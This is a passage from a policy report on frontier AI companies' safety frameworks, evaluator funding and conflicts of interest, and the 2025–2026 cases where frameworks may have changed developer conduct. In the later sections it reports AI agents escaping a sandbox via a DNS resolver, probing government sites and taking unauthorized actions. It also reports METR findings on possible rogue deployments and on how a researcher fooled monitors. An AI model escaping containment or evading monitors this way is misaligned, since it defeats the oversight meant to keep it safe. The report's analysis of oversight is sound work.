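Grading a text can also miss a broken promise. xAI's framework commits the company to sharing test results, but Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, where companies usually publish them. A draft of the framework had included thresholds for hacking ability that Grok 4 exceeded when it came out in July 2025. The final version, published the next month, omitted those thresholds, so someone who graded only that version would not have known that Grok 4 had exceeded them.

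There is some evidence that companies with better frameworks also test better. In the Index's separate grades for risk assessment, which cover the tests companies carried out, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got C+. Meta got D+, xAI got D- and the four companies without a framework all failed. But the same panel graded both domains, and a company that publishes little will do badly in each. A large safety team could also produce both a better framework and better tests, even if the framework did not improve the tests.

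The pattern does not hold for current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got C- and Meta, which has a framework, got D-. That domain includes privacy and performance on safety benchmarks, so it is a poor test of documents meant to prevent catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers for the winter 2025 edition had already noted a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practices.

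### Standards borrowed from nuclear power and aviation

SaferAI based its criteria on risk management in older industries because regulators and the public may expect AI companies to offer similar assurance. Stelling and colleagues call this an aspirational standard and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

The comparison works badly for probabilities. A nuclear operator can estimate how often a pump fails because the industry has run many pumps for many years. Nobody has a similar record of AI-assisted pandemics, and terrorists change their methods when a safeguard stops them. Any probability a company wrote down would be largely a guess. Publishing it would still be useful, because outsiders could dispute it and would notice if the company later accepted a higher risk.

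Companies also cite uncertainty to defend themselves, as Microsoft did when it argued for qualitative thresholds. Cohere left out the risk of models copying themselves because it thought the research lacked clear threat models. xAI reserves the right to release a model that does badly on a benchmark if the expected benefits outweigh the risk. Z.ai said in the institute's survey that it had an internal strategy for existential risk but had not published one, and that solutions in the field were still uncertain.

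Many companies have no internal audit or named risk officer, although neither requires new science and some AI companies already have them. Uncertainty is a good reason not to put a number on the chance of a catastrophe, but it does not explain these gaps. Combining the best score any company received on each criterion gives 75% for governance and 39% for risk analysis, so most companies could improve soonest in governance.

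According to the Future of Life Institute, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the bill's rules on frameworks. An auditor with access to a company's records could find a broken promise that someone grading only the published framework would miss.

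## How philanthropic funders support the work and judge it

Companies will pay for the audits that Illinois requires of them. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to please the client, especially because there are only a handful of possible clients. Frontier developers could easily afford to pay for every outside evaluation of their models. Donors have still paid for work that the companies need, mainly because a favourable verdict is more convincing when the evaluator did not need the company's money.

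### Should an evaluator charge the company?

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it relies on free use of their models. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, cited this free access as an example of its conflicting incentives in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum. At the time, METR was also open to donations from AI company employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now excludes all donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

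Refusing this money makes it harder for METR to grow. METR needs researchers who understand how the companies train their models, and the companies compete for the same people. Barnes wrote that fundraising was limiting METR's recruitment to some degree, especially with pay at AI companies rising so fast.

Apollo Research charges. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says that it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. It has four rules to protect its judgment:

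- It refuses work if the payment depends on the outcome.
- It takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- It removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from the evaluation of that company.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its results.

The first rule stops a company from paying for a particular verdict. It doesn't address the usual worry about auditors, which is that they might judge a company favorably in the hope of getting more work from it.

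Apollo now has another reason to keep developers happy. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. It had raised money from investors to build tools that monitor AI agents, and it planned to sell the tools first to companies that lead in developing or using such agents. These customers could include developers whose models it evaluates. The rule against other grants and investments does not seem to cover ordinary sales.

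Apollo argued that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work. To protect its mission, it reserved one of its three board seats for a director independent of the company and its funders. This director may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The seat is a useful safeguard, but the other two directors can outvote this one.

Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, relies heavily on grants but also does paid work. The paid projects listed on its *Support us* page include model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024.

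METR's policy is better for judging whether a company's safety argument is sound, because when METR agrees that a risk is low, nobody has to wonder whether it was protecting a fee. The case for donations is weaker for routine tests with clear scoring, which leave less room for leniency. Charging for those tests would leave more donated money for work that companies won't pay for, such as grading their frameworks.

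### The main donors and grants

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, more than doubled its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August of that year alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

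Most of this money has little to do with frameworks. The largest AI safety grant in Coefficient's history is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. The table lists grants to organisations that test models, study company policy or supply evidence that evaluators use.

| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Apollo Research, start-up costs | $1.5 million | June 2023 |
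| Open Philanthropy | Apollo Research, general support | $2.2 million | 2024 |
| Open Philanthropy | GovAI, ten grants | $13.0 million | 2020 to February 2025 |
| Open Philanthropy | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11.5 million over two years | 2025 |
| Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving | Redwood Research | More than $70 million over two years | 2026 |
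| Audacious Project | METR | About $17 million | October 2024 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | METR | $548,000, including a matching pledge | 2025 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | GovAI | $756,000, including a matching pledge | 2025 |

Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* and *Apollo Research — General Support* record donations that helped build Apollo, which now has investors. When Apollo became a company, it had an outside firm value the intellectual property it wanted to keep, and paid the nonprofit that amount. Apollo says it had always told foundations such a change was possible.

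About $9.9 million of GovAI's total was general support, according to Open Philanthropy's list of grants. A research group with general support can choose its own questions, so it can criticise a company's new policy without first seeking funding to do so. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* records general support for that institute too, a think tank that also works on standards. One of the grants most closely related to frameworks was much smaller, at $200,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Standards Lab — AI Standards and Risk Management Frameworks*.

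The Audacious Project is a group of donors based at TED, the conference organisation, and its backers include the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with RAND to test models for dangerous capabilities. METR's share was its first funding on an institutional scale. According to RAND's *Canary*, RAND also puts some of its own discretionary research money into related work.

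The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Most of its 2025 support for METR and GovAI was in matching pledges, which normally pay out only as other people give. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists $120,000 outright and $428,000 in matching pledges, and its *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* lists $60,000 outright and $696,000 in matching pledges. METR also names Schmidt Sciences as a donor but doesn't give an amount.

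### Money from companies and governments

Some money that looks philanthropic comes from the developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Its AI Safety Fund began that October with more than $10 million from those four companies and several philanthropists. A shared fund makes evaluators less dependent on any one company, but its corporate contributors would all benefit from lenient evaluators.

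The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, could give far more. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025) put its initial stake in the company at roughly $130 billion. Giving away 1% of that in a year would be $1.3 billion, on the scale of Coefficient's plans for 2026. But the foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's success, and a committee of its board also hears disputes between OpenAI and the company's outside assessors. An assessor that relied on the foundation's grants would hardly be independent of OpenAI.

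METR receives some government money. It counts Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks. Governments have less reason than developers to want reassuring findings, though a regulator might be reluctant to pay for criticism of its own rules.

### What regular reviews would cost

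METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 took about 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks, or 0.53 person-years (2.5 × 11 ÷ 52). At an assumed $400,000 per person per year, which is not METR's figure, one such review costs about $210,000 in staff time.

| Programme | Person-years per year | At $400,000 each | At $800,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 0.53 | $0.21 million | $0.42 million |
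| Four reviews a year at each of four companies | 8.5 | $3.4 million | $6.8 million |
| The same, with a second independent team | 16.9 | $6.8 million | $13.5 million |

Four 11-week reviews take 44 weeks, so each company would have two or three assessors on site for most of the year. METR's share of the Canary money would pay for one team at each company for five years at the lower salary.

The true cost would be higher because a review also needs managers, lawyers, secure equipment and computing, some of which the companies now provide free. Evaluators also have to develop their methods between reviews. In late 2025, METR told donors that each of its three main lines of research could use about $5 million in the following year. Even so, a few large donors could pay for regular reviews of the leading developers without much difficulty. Finding enough qualified assessors and persuading the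 companies to admit them would probably be harder.

### How a funder chooses

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, invited work on "frontier company policy", including if-then commitments, incident reporting and third-party audits. Applicants spent about an hour on an initial form, and Coefficient aimed to answer within three weeks. Those who passed this stage wrote a full proposal, which Coefficient expected to take two to six hours. A staff member then investigated promising proposals and settled the budgets with the applicants.

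Coefficient considered the applicant's track record and judgment, the project's risks and whether the budget was reasonable. For a new grantee, it usually preferred to start with $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, then renew the grant if the work went well. An earlier call, Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, offered $200,000 to $5 million per grant and sought ways to give outside evaluators better access to models.

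The first criterion was the theory of change, an account of how the money would lead to less risk. For a review of one developer, it might have four steps:

1. The developer shows the evaluator evidence that it has not published.
2. The evaluator finds places where the evidence does not support the developer's conclusions.
3. The evaluator publishes these findings or takes them to the developer's board.
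4. The developer improves its safeguards, or a regulator makes it do so.

Each step can fail. Part of METR's autumn assessment failed at the first step because Anthropic withdrew it midway, which was not METR's fault. Redactions can weaken the third step. A funder should therefore ask to see an access agreement before it commits most of the money, and should also ask what the evaluator would do if the company changed its mind.

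A funder also needs to ask what would happen without the grant. Levine (2019) wrote in *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* that Open Philanthropy's staff were wary when a well-funded organisation offered them an appealing project, because the organisation might do it anyway. Suppose an evaluator has $10 million in unrestricted funds and already plans to review Google. A donor who gives $210,000 for that review frees $210,000 for the evaluator's next priority, so the donor should judge the grant by that priority.

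Staff also asked who else ought to pay, and why they weren't paying. The obvious candidate to pay for a review of a developer is the developer itself, but its money would make the result less credible. That reason is much less persuasive for a group that already accepts fees. Another donor might also pay. A reply to Barnes on the Effective Altruism Forum praised METR's work but argued that small donors might do more good elsewhere, since METR had shown with Canary that it could raise money from large funders.

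Open Philanthropy required its investigators to present the best argument that a grant would achieve nothing before recommending it, and encouraged them to make predictions that could be checked later. For example, an investigator might give a 70% chance that a funded evaluator publishes by October, and a 40% chance that the company changes a safeguard within six months of publication. If the first prediction comes true and the second does not, the evaluator did its job, but the theory that publication would lead the company to change may be wrong.

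### Larger grants and faster decisions

Levine wrote that applicants often asked for too little because they were guessing what a funder would accept. Asking them what they would do with twice the money, Levine added, sometimes led to a much better grant. Coefficient now pushes its strongest grantees to spend more on computing and salaries. Coefficient's renewal grant to Epoch AI is more than double its total funding for Epoch over the previous four years.

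Coefficient has also cut approval steps. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides its main investigator. In one case, Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety.

Speed helps because an evaluator that waits six months for money may find that the models it planned to test are obsolete. But the total has grown roughly sixfold in two years, and Coefficient calls staff time its main constraint. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, estimates that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, through gifts and investments, and says very few people are available to vet the opportunities. With more money and fewer approvals, it becomes more important to check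 afterwards whether grants worked.

### What donors learn afterwards

METR's progress reports are an example of the information available to donors. They are illustrated summaries of a few pages, most useful when read in sequence.

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August leads with its evaluation of GPT-5. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about the model made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. The report also describes a randomised trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools were making them faster. The result surprised METR and suggested that AI was speeding up research less than people thought. Its prominence in the report suggests that METR was not trying only to alarm its donors.

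The next report, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November, listed plans that donors could check. METR intended to produce the first comprehensive assessments of near-term loss-of-control risk across the industry, develop better measures of dangerous capabilities, and establish "scaling laws" for how well automated monitors catch misbehaviour as models improve. It was also running a larger version of the developer trial, with around 40 participants instead of 16.

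METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June shows that it largely delivered the first of these. Its Frontier Risk Report covered four companies and concluded that their internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from a company actively investigating. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

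The same report describes a METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic and played a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same.

The report does not return to the scaling laws or the larger trial. METR may have dealt with both over the winter, but a donor would have to look elsewhere or ask METR to find out. None of the three reports gives a budget or project costs, so a donor cannot tell whether the risk report cost $500,000 or $5 million.

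Evaluators also use their progress reports to raise money. METR tells donors that no earlier outside study of catastrophic AI risk was as rigorous as its Frontier Risk Report, and its summer 2025 report names 13 media outlets that had covered its work. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) opens with the organization's tests of OpenAI's o1 model and the press coverage they received. Such attention may help an evaluator influence a company, but it is poor evidence that the evaluator has done so. Donors would learn more from a page listing what METR had asked each company to change and what the company did.

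Funders publish less about their own results. Open Philanthropy used to include its predictions in public descriptions of grants. By 2019 it had stopped, though it still tracked them internally and used them in renewal decisions. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, its broad public account of its early work in this area, summarizes priorities and grants but does not record which predictions came true.

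The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) sets a clear goal of making it possible by 2027 for any new AI system to undergo rigorous safety evaluations before release, but it lists no updates on progress. Outsiders can see when a funder renews a grant, which suggests that the funder was satisfied, but not what it expected or how often it has been wrong. Coefficient could publish its old predictions after two or three years, with sensitive details removed, with little harm to its grantees.

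### Donors with a stake in the companies

Several donors who fund scrutiny of AI developers have also invested in Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna has provided most of Coefficient's money, took part in the same round, as did Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google and co-founder of Schmidt Sciences. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose AI Safety Index gives Anthropic its highest grades.

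METR's ban on gifts from employees, which stops a junior engineer at Anthropic from giving even $100, does not cover these investors. A fund that distributes an early investor's money can give METR hundreds of thousands of dollars. But these sums are small compared with METR's other income. The 2025 award from Tallinn's fund, including the matching pledge, was about 3% of METR's share of the Canary money.

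There is also no sign that these donations have led evaluators to treat Anthropic more gently. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence and redactions, and independent experts decide the grades in the Index. But outsiders can see only the criticisms that an evaluator chose to publish. Evaluators could make a simple improvement by stating in each review which of their large donors hold shares in the company.

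Karnofsky is the best-known case of overlapping roles. METR's *Holden Karnofsky* confirms that he was an unpaid adviser to METR and Director of AI Strategy at Open Philanthropy. It also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He therefore helped shape safety frameworks while his household had a large financial stake in how strict they were. He later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite of its safety framework that dropped its promise to pause.

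Karnofsky has been open about this conflict. He has said that he regularly raises it at the start of meetings, and that his wife has pledged 80% of her Anthropic shares to charity, though the pledge is not legally binding. He no longer has a role at METR. These are good answers to a charge of secrecy or simple greed, but someone so close to a company may still find its reasoning more persuasive than a stranger would, and readers can't tell from his disclosures how much to allow for that.

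Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires grant investigators to keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that could affect their work, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a remedy, which may be telling the other approvers about the conflict, bringing in an independent reviewer or removing the investigator from the case. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, and Coefficient discourages them from joining grantees' boards.

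This is a sensible policy for employees, but its public summary does not cover investments held by the donors whose money Coefficient distributes. The policy also relies on people to disclose their ties, and the shorter approval process leaves fewer colleagues to notice an omission. Coefficient is encouraging staff at frontier AI companies to leave and start safety projects, so more of its grantees may soon have founders who own shares in the companies they study. Apollo removes people from an evaluation if they have a financial interest, and the same rule would be a good condition for grants to such groups.

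Donors can also push an evaluator to overstate danger. Many give because they think AI could cause a catastrophe, so an evaluator that kept finding little risk might struggle to raise money. METR's record is reassuring here too, because it has published results that made AI look less useful and has agreed with Anthropic that some risks were low.

Having many donors partly relieves both kinds of pressure, because an evaluator can lose one and keep working. METR names more than a dozen individuals, foundations and funds as donors. Coefficient Giving is not among them, though the list is incomplete. If METR does avoid the largest funder, it protects itself from that funder's conflicts but takes more of the money available from other donors, so smaller evaluators and watchdogs have to depend more on Coefficient. Coefficient has begun to broaden its own sources. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO*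 reports that it directed over $200 million that year from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, more than double the previous year's figure. That helps only if the new donors are independent of the AI companies, and some of the next large fortunes in philanthropy will probably come from shares in those companies.

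## Whether frameworks have changed what developers do

Funders, evaluators and graders all assume that a framework can make a company behave differently. To show that it has, it is not enough that the company acted safely after publishing one, because it might have done the same anyway. Nobody can rerun the past without the document, but three questions help to narrow down the explanations:

- Did the framework call for the act in advance? A rule written beforehand can't be a justification invented afterwards.
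- Did the act cost the company something? A company doesn't need a rule to make it do what already pays.
- Could a law, government pressure, an incident or commercial interest explain the act instead?

### Anthropic's protections for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and applied its ASL-3 protections for the first time. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it said it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. The policy then in force required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it.

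Anthropic had therefore committed itself in advance. The protections also required extra computing power to run the classifiers that read prompts and answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers estimated that an improved version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model. The security standard required more than 100 separate controls, according to the announcement. These measures cost money, but much less than holding back a finished model would.

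Outside pressure explains little of this. No American law required the protections, the EU's duties for developers did not begin until August, and no public incident had forced Anthropic to add them. Commercial interest is a stronger alternative explanation. Few paying customers want help with a biological weapon, so Anthropic lost little revenue by refusing, and a single attack traced to its model would have been ruinous.

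Anthropic has also built safeguards that its framework did not require. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions that the company's models normally have cyber safeguards, which Anthropic had switched off for certain tests. Anthropic would probably also have built some protection against biological weapons without a framework.

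The framework probably affected how strong the protections were and when they were ready. Karnofsky's account supports this. He recalls staff working hard towards ASL-3 because the policy required it. A company that wanted only to protect its reputation could have launched with a weaker filter and improved it later. Even so, Anthropic did not apply the protections everywhere it should have, since contractors used the models without classifiers for eleven months.

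### The standard Anthropic narrowed eight days earlier

On 14 May 2025, eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop. The framework had not required this change, which spared the company some difficult work.

Anthropic's explanation, that jailbreaks mattered more than theft for this kind of danger, is reasonable. But Anthropic could have made this argument at any time in the seven months after it last rewrote the standard, and it did so in May, in the last days before it had to comply. Most likely, it was not going to meet the old wording in time, or could not be sure that it would.

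The rule had some force in this case, even though Anthropic could rewrite it in a week. Outsiders could not inspect the company's security, so it could have missed the standard without telling anyone. Instead it published an amendment that critics were bound to notice, which suggests that people inside felt they had to follow the text. Anthropic also kept the rest of the standard.

### OpenAI's first High designation for biology

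OpenAI faced the same decision that summer. In June 2025, it described how it would strengthen its safeguards and testing as its models approached the High threshold for biology. On 17 July, it launched ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm and was acting as a precaution.

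The framework clearly required this, because OpenAI had promised in April not to deploy a High model until it had sufficiently minimised the risks. The safeguards cost money to run and blocked some legitimate questions from biologists, but there is no public sign that they delayed the launch. OpenAI later cited the episode as an example of the framework guiding it through a change in capability.

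Anthropic's example may also have influenced OpenAI. Anthropic had announced similar protections eight weeks earlier, and OpenAI would have looked careless without them. In that case, a rival's framework would have affected OpenAI's decision. Such influence could also spread through hiring. Amodei says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

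This is plausible, but it is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that job candidates may praise a practice to seem a good cultural fit, which would mislead rivals about how much it matters to recruits. OpenAI also had its own biology threshold by December 2023, so it did not need to borrow the idea.

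### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped parts of its work several times in 2026, and news reports often ran these pauses together. They had different causes.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Late July, for two weeks | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The attack on Hugging Face |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls | Tests suggesting that Astra might be at the Critical level |
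| Still on hold on 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | A demand for more evidence of alignment, after both events |
| From 25 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent's escape to the internet on 20 September |

The July pause was a response to the incident. Altman said the attack "forced" OpenAI to stop, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and OpenAI had not classified any model as Critical. The company's monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run in which models used tools.

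OpenAI said the pause caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that the new monitoring increased the computing needed for the monitored work by about 20%. In the same statement, it said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". In this case, OpenAI changed its conduct first and promised to revise the framework afterwards.

OpenAI and Anthropic faced other pressures too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the incidents had worried researchers across the industry, and that both companies had to get through a voluntary federal review whose details were not public. In late July, more than a thousand employees of the leading companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support ways of slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported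 that some people in the industry saw the later training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic as a direct result of the letter.

### The restrictions on Astra

The August restrictions on Astra are much better evidence for the framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. OpenAI acted before establishing that Astra was Critical, so if anything it did more than the framework required.

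The framework's effect is hard to isolate because OpenAI was already tightening security in response to the Hugging Face attack. After the attack, it required monitoring for any reinforcement learning or evaluation that involved tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. But on 7 August, once it decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. It also applied its strictest security to work involving Astra or other cyber models.

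The attack on Hugging Face can explain the rules that both models shared, but it does not so easily explain why Astra got stricter rules on the day OpenAI concluded that the model might have reached a threshold. A sensible company might have been more careful anyway with a model that was better at hacking, but the framework gave OpenAI a definition to check the test results against and an obligation that depended on the answer.

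It is hard to tell how much this delayed the release, because nobody outside OpenAI knows when the model would otherwise have come out. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads had not yet been moved to more secure systems, but OpenAI still released the model on 3 September.

### The second escape

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent doing a search task was supposed to work with a stored copy of the web. It found it could reach a DNS resolver, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. This was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since it announced its new security measures in August (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

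OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Its incident report gives a reason that resembles an if-then commitment: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet" (quoted in IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). That assumption proved false, so OpenAI no longer had an argument that the training was safe.

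Writing down a safety argument can usefully affect what a company does, because it makes an escape harder to treat as bad luck. If the company has written that safety depends on the model having no internet access, an escape shows that this specific premise has failed. OpenAI said it would resume only after confirming the fix and attacking the system again to look for other gaps.

The incident and the publicity could still explain the pause without the safety case. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed unexpected behaviour by its agents on federal websites. Lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, but President Trump said that the US would not be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI was probably not responding to pressure from the White House.

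OpenAI also withdrew the planned release of GPT-6.1, Hale (2026) reported on 29 September in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. The company later said the model needed more time to meet its safety requirements, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese account of the companies' plans.

OpenAI has since made pausing easier. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November, sets out safeguards from training to release. InfoQ reports that these include Control Room, a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If Control Room itself fails, the research models stop too. A company with such a system can pause its work for an hour to check something suspicious, which is much easier to justify than a two-week shutdown.

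### Anthropic's pauses and its November delay

Anthropic stopped some of its work in the summer of 2026, after its models entered other organisations' systems during tests. By the start of September it had resumed most of this work under new safeguards, according to Axios. Its policy probably did not require the pause, because the incidents involved hacking, for which the policy has no threshold.

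The November delay is a more interesting case because no incident prompted it. Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until at least January. InfoQ has the fullest account of what it planned to do in the meantime:

- It had moved dozens of technical staff from work on capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and planned to move more than 100 others.
- It was cleaning up its training data and reinforcement learning environments to improve the model's alignment.
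- It had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, to make the weights harder to steal.
- It had begun to require a safety assessment of any important new algorithm before using it in training.

Moving senior staff off capabilities work is probably the best sign that Anthropic was serious. A company can announce a delay that it would have needed anyway, perhaps because its chips were late, but it would then have no reason to reassign those people. Amodei said the reassignments would be lasting.

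Six weeks is also a meaningful delay at Anthropic's current speed. If the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, as METR estimated, a six-week delay could lose as much progress as the company used to make in 12 weeks. The actual loss is smaller, because other research continues while pre-training is delayed.

The 14-day wait is a much smaller burden. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety research straight away. Suppose the new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the old one. In 14 days with the old model, they do work that would take just under 12 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back a little over two days. At the same speedup, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would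 set them back 10 to 15 days.

Amodei argues that even a 14-day wait prevents the tightest feedback loop, in which a model starts improving its successor as soon as its own training ends. The wait also gives people some time to study the model before they use it in the research. Anthropic may lengthen the wait later.

### Did the framework or the chief executive decide?

The evidence suggests that the chief executive took these steps at his own discretion. Amodei calls them "voluntary and unilateral" and says they demonstrate that Anthropic believes in five principles he has proposed for legislation. The 14-day wait is a short version of one of those principles, and version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy does not require it.

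The policy requires a delay in some circumstances, but those do not seem to have existed. Anthropic would have needed clear evidence that it was well ahead of its rivals, or that every rival with a similar model was well protected. It has not publicly claimed either. The second would have been hard to argue two months after one of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet.

The framework may still have had some influence. Anthropic had said on 10 November that it met the automated research threshold, which made a distant concern a current one. The delay also gave it more time for work already on its Roadmap, including the monitoring of its AI development that it had promised to have in place by 1 January. Amodei decided that this work was worth waiting for.

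In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but nine months later it chose a short delay anyway. Karnofsky could fairly say that the company acted responsibly without being forced to. A critic could reply that the company can reverse such a choice without having to admit that it broke a promise.

Commercial motives are harder to assess. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that Anthropic had raised $81 billion in a record stock market debut on 19 November, eleven days before it announced the delay. Anthropic had just taken investors' money, which gave it an obvious reason not to slow down, but it could also afford to wait more easily than it could a month earlier.

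Critics see the delay as part of a lobbying campaign. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that model legislation circulated by Anthropic would cover models trained with 10²⁵ operations. InfoQ quotes him as saying that today's leading models are trained with about 10²⁷. A threshold a hundred times lower would cover many smaller competitors. If that is right, a visible sacrifice would help Anthropic win support for a law that would hurt its rivals more. But a lobbying motive explains the announcement better than it explains the transfer of more than 100 people.

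### A release held back

Anthropic also paused the general release of some advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This step may have more to do with the framework. According to InfoQ, internal tests had shown that Anthropic's misuse classifiers were not good enough for stronger models.

Whether the policy required Anthropic to hold back the models depends on what the weak classifiers were meant to block. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, or better ones, against known chemical and biological weapons. Holding back the models was therefore close to what the policy requires if the weak classifiers were the biological ones, but discretionary if they were the ones for hacking. It is unclear from the published accounts which they were.

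Anthropic also postponed full internal use of one model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. Here too Anthropic went beyond its policy, which requires the company to report on a riskier internal model but does not make staff wait to use it.

### Safety reports that came late or not at all

In 2025, three developers failed to publish a safety report when they released a model.

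Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and published a model card about three weeks later. The company said the first release had been experimental, but anyone could use the model in the meantime, so the label did not reduce whatever risks the card was supposed to describe. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

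OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card and said it would not write one because the model was not at the frontier. This is a better defence than Google's, since OpenAI already sold more capable models. But the developer decides what counts as the frontier and has an interest in defining it narrowly.

xAI has the weakest case. It presented Grok 4 on 9 July as the most intelligent model in the world, so it could hardly claim that the model was too minor for a report. The model card appeared on 20 August, six weeks later. At the launch, xAI had published only a draft of its framework.

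Each of these reports would have cost little compared with training the model. Companies following their frameworks had to test the models anyway, and writing up the results takes perhaps a few weeks of staff time. The most likely explanation for the delays is that the companies did not want to hold up a launch for a document. If a company won't delay a launch by a few weeks to publish its test results, it is hard to be confident that it would delay one by six months to improve its security.

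These lapses are stronger evidence against voluntary promises in general than against frameworks, because the clearest commitments to publish were those companies made to governments, at the White House in 2023 and at Seoul in 2024. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a summary of this kind, so prompt reports will be weaker evidence that companies keep their voluntary promises.

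### The cases compared

| Case | Did the framework call for it? | Cost to the company | Other explanations | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, May 2025 | Yes | Moderate | Reputation | Fairly strong |
| Anthropic's narrower security standard, May 2025 | No | None; it saved work | A revised view of the threat | Mostly against |
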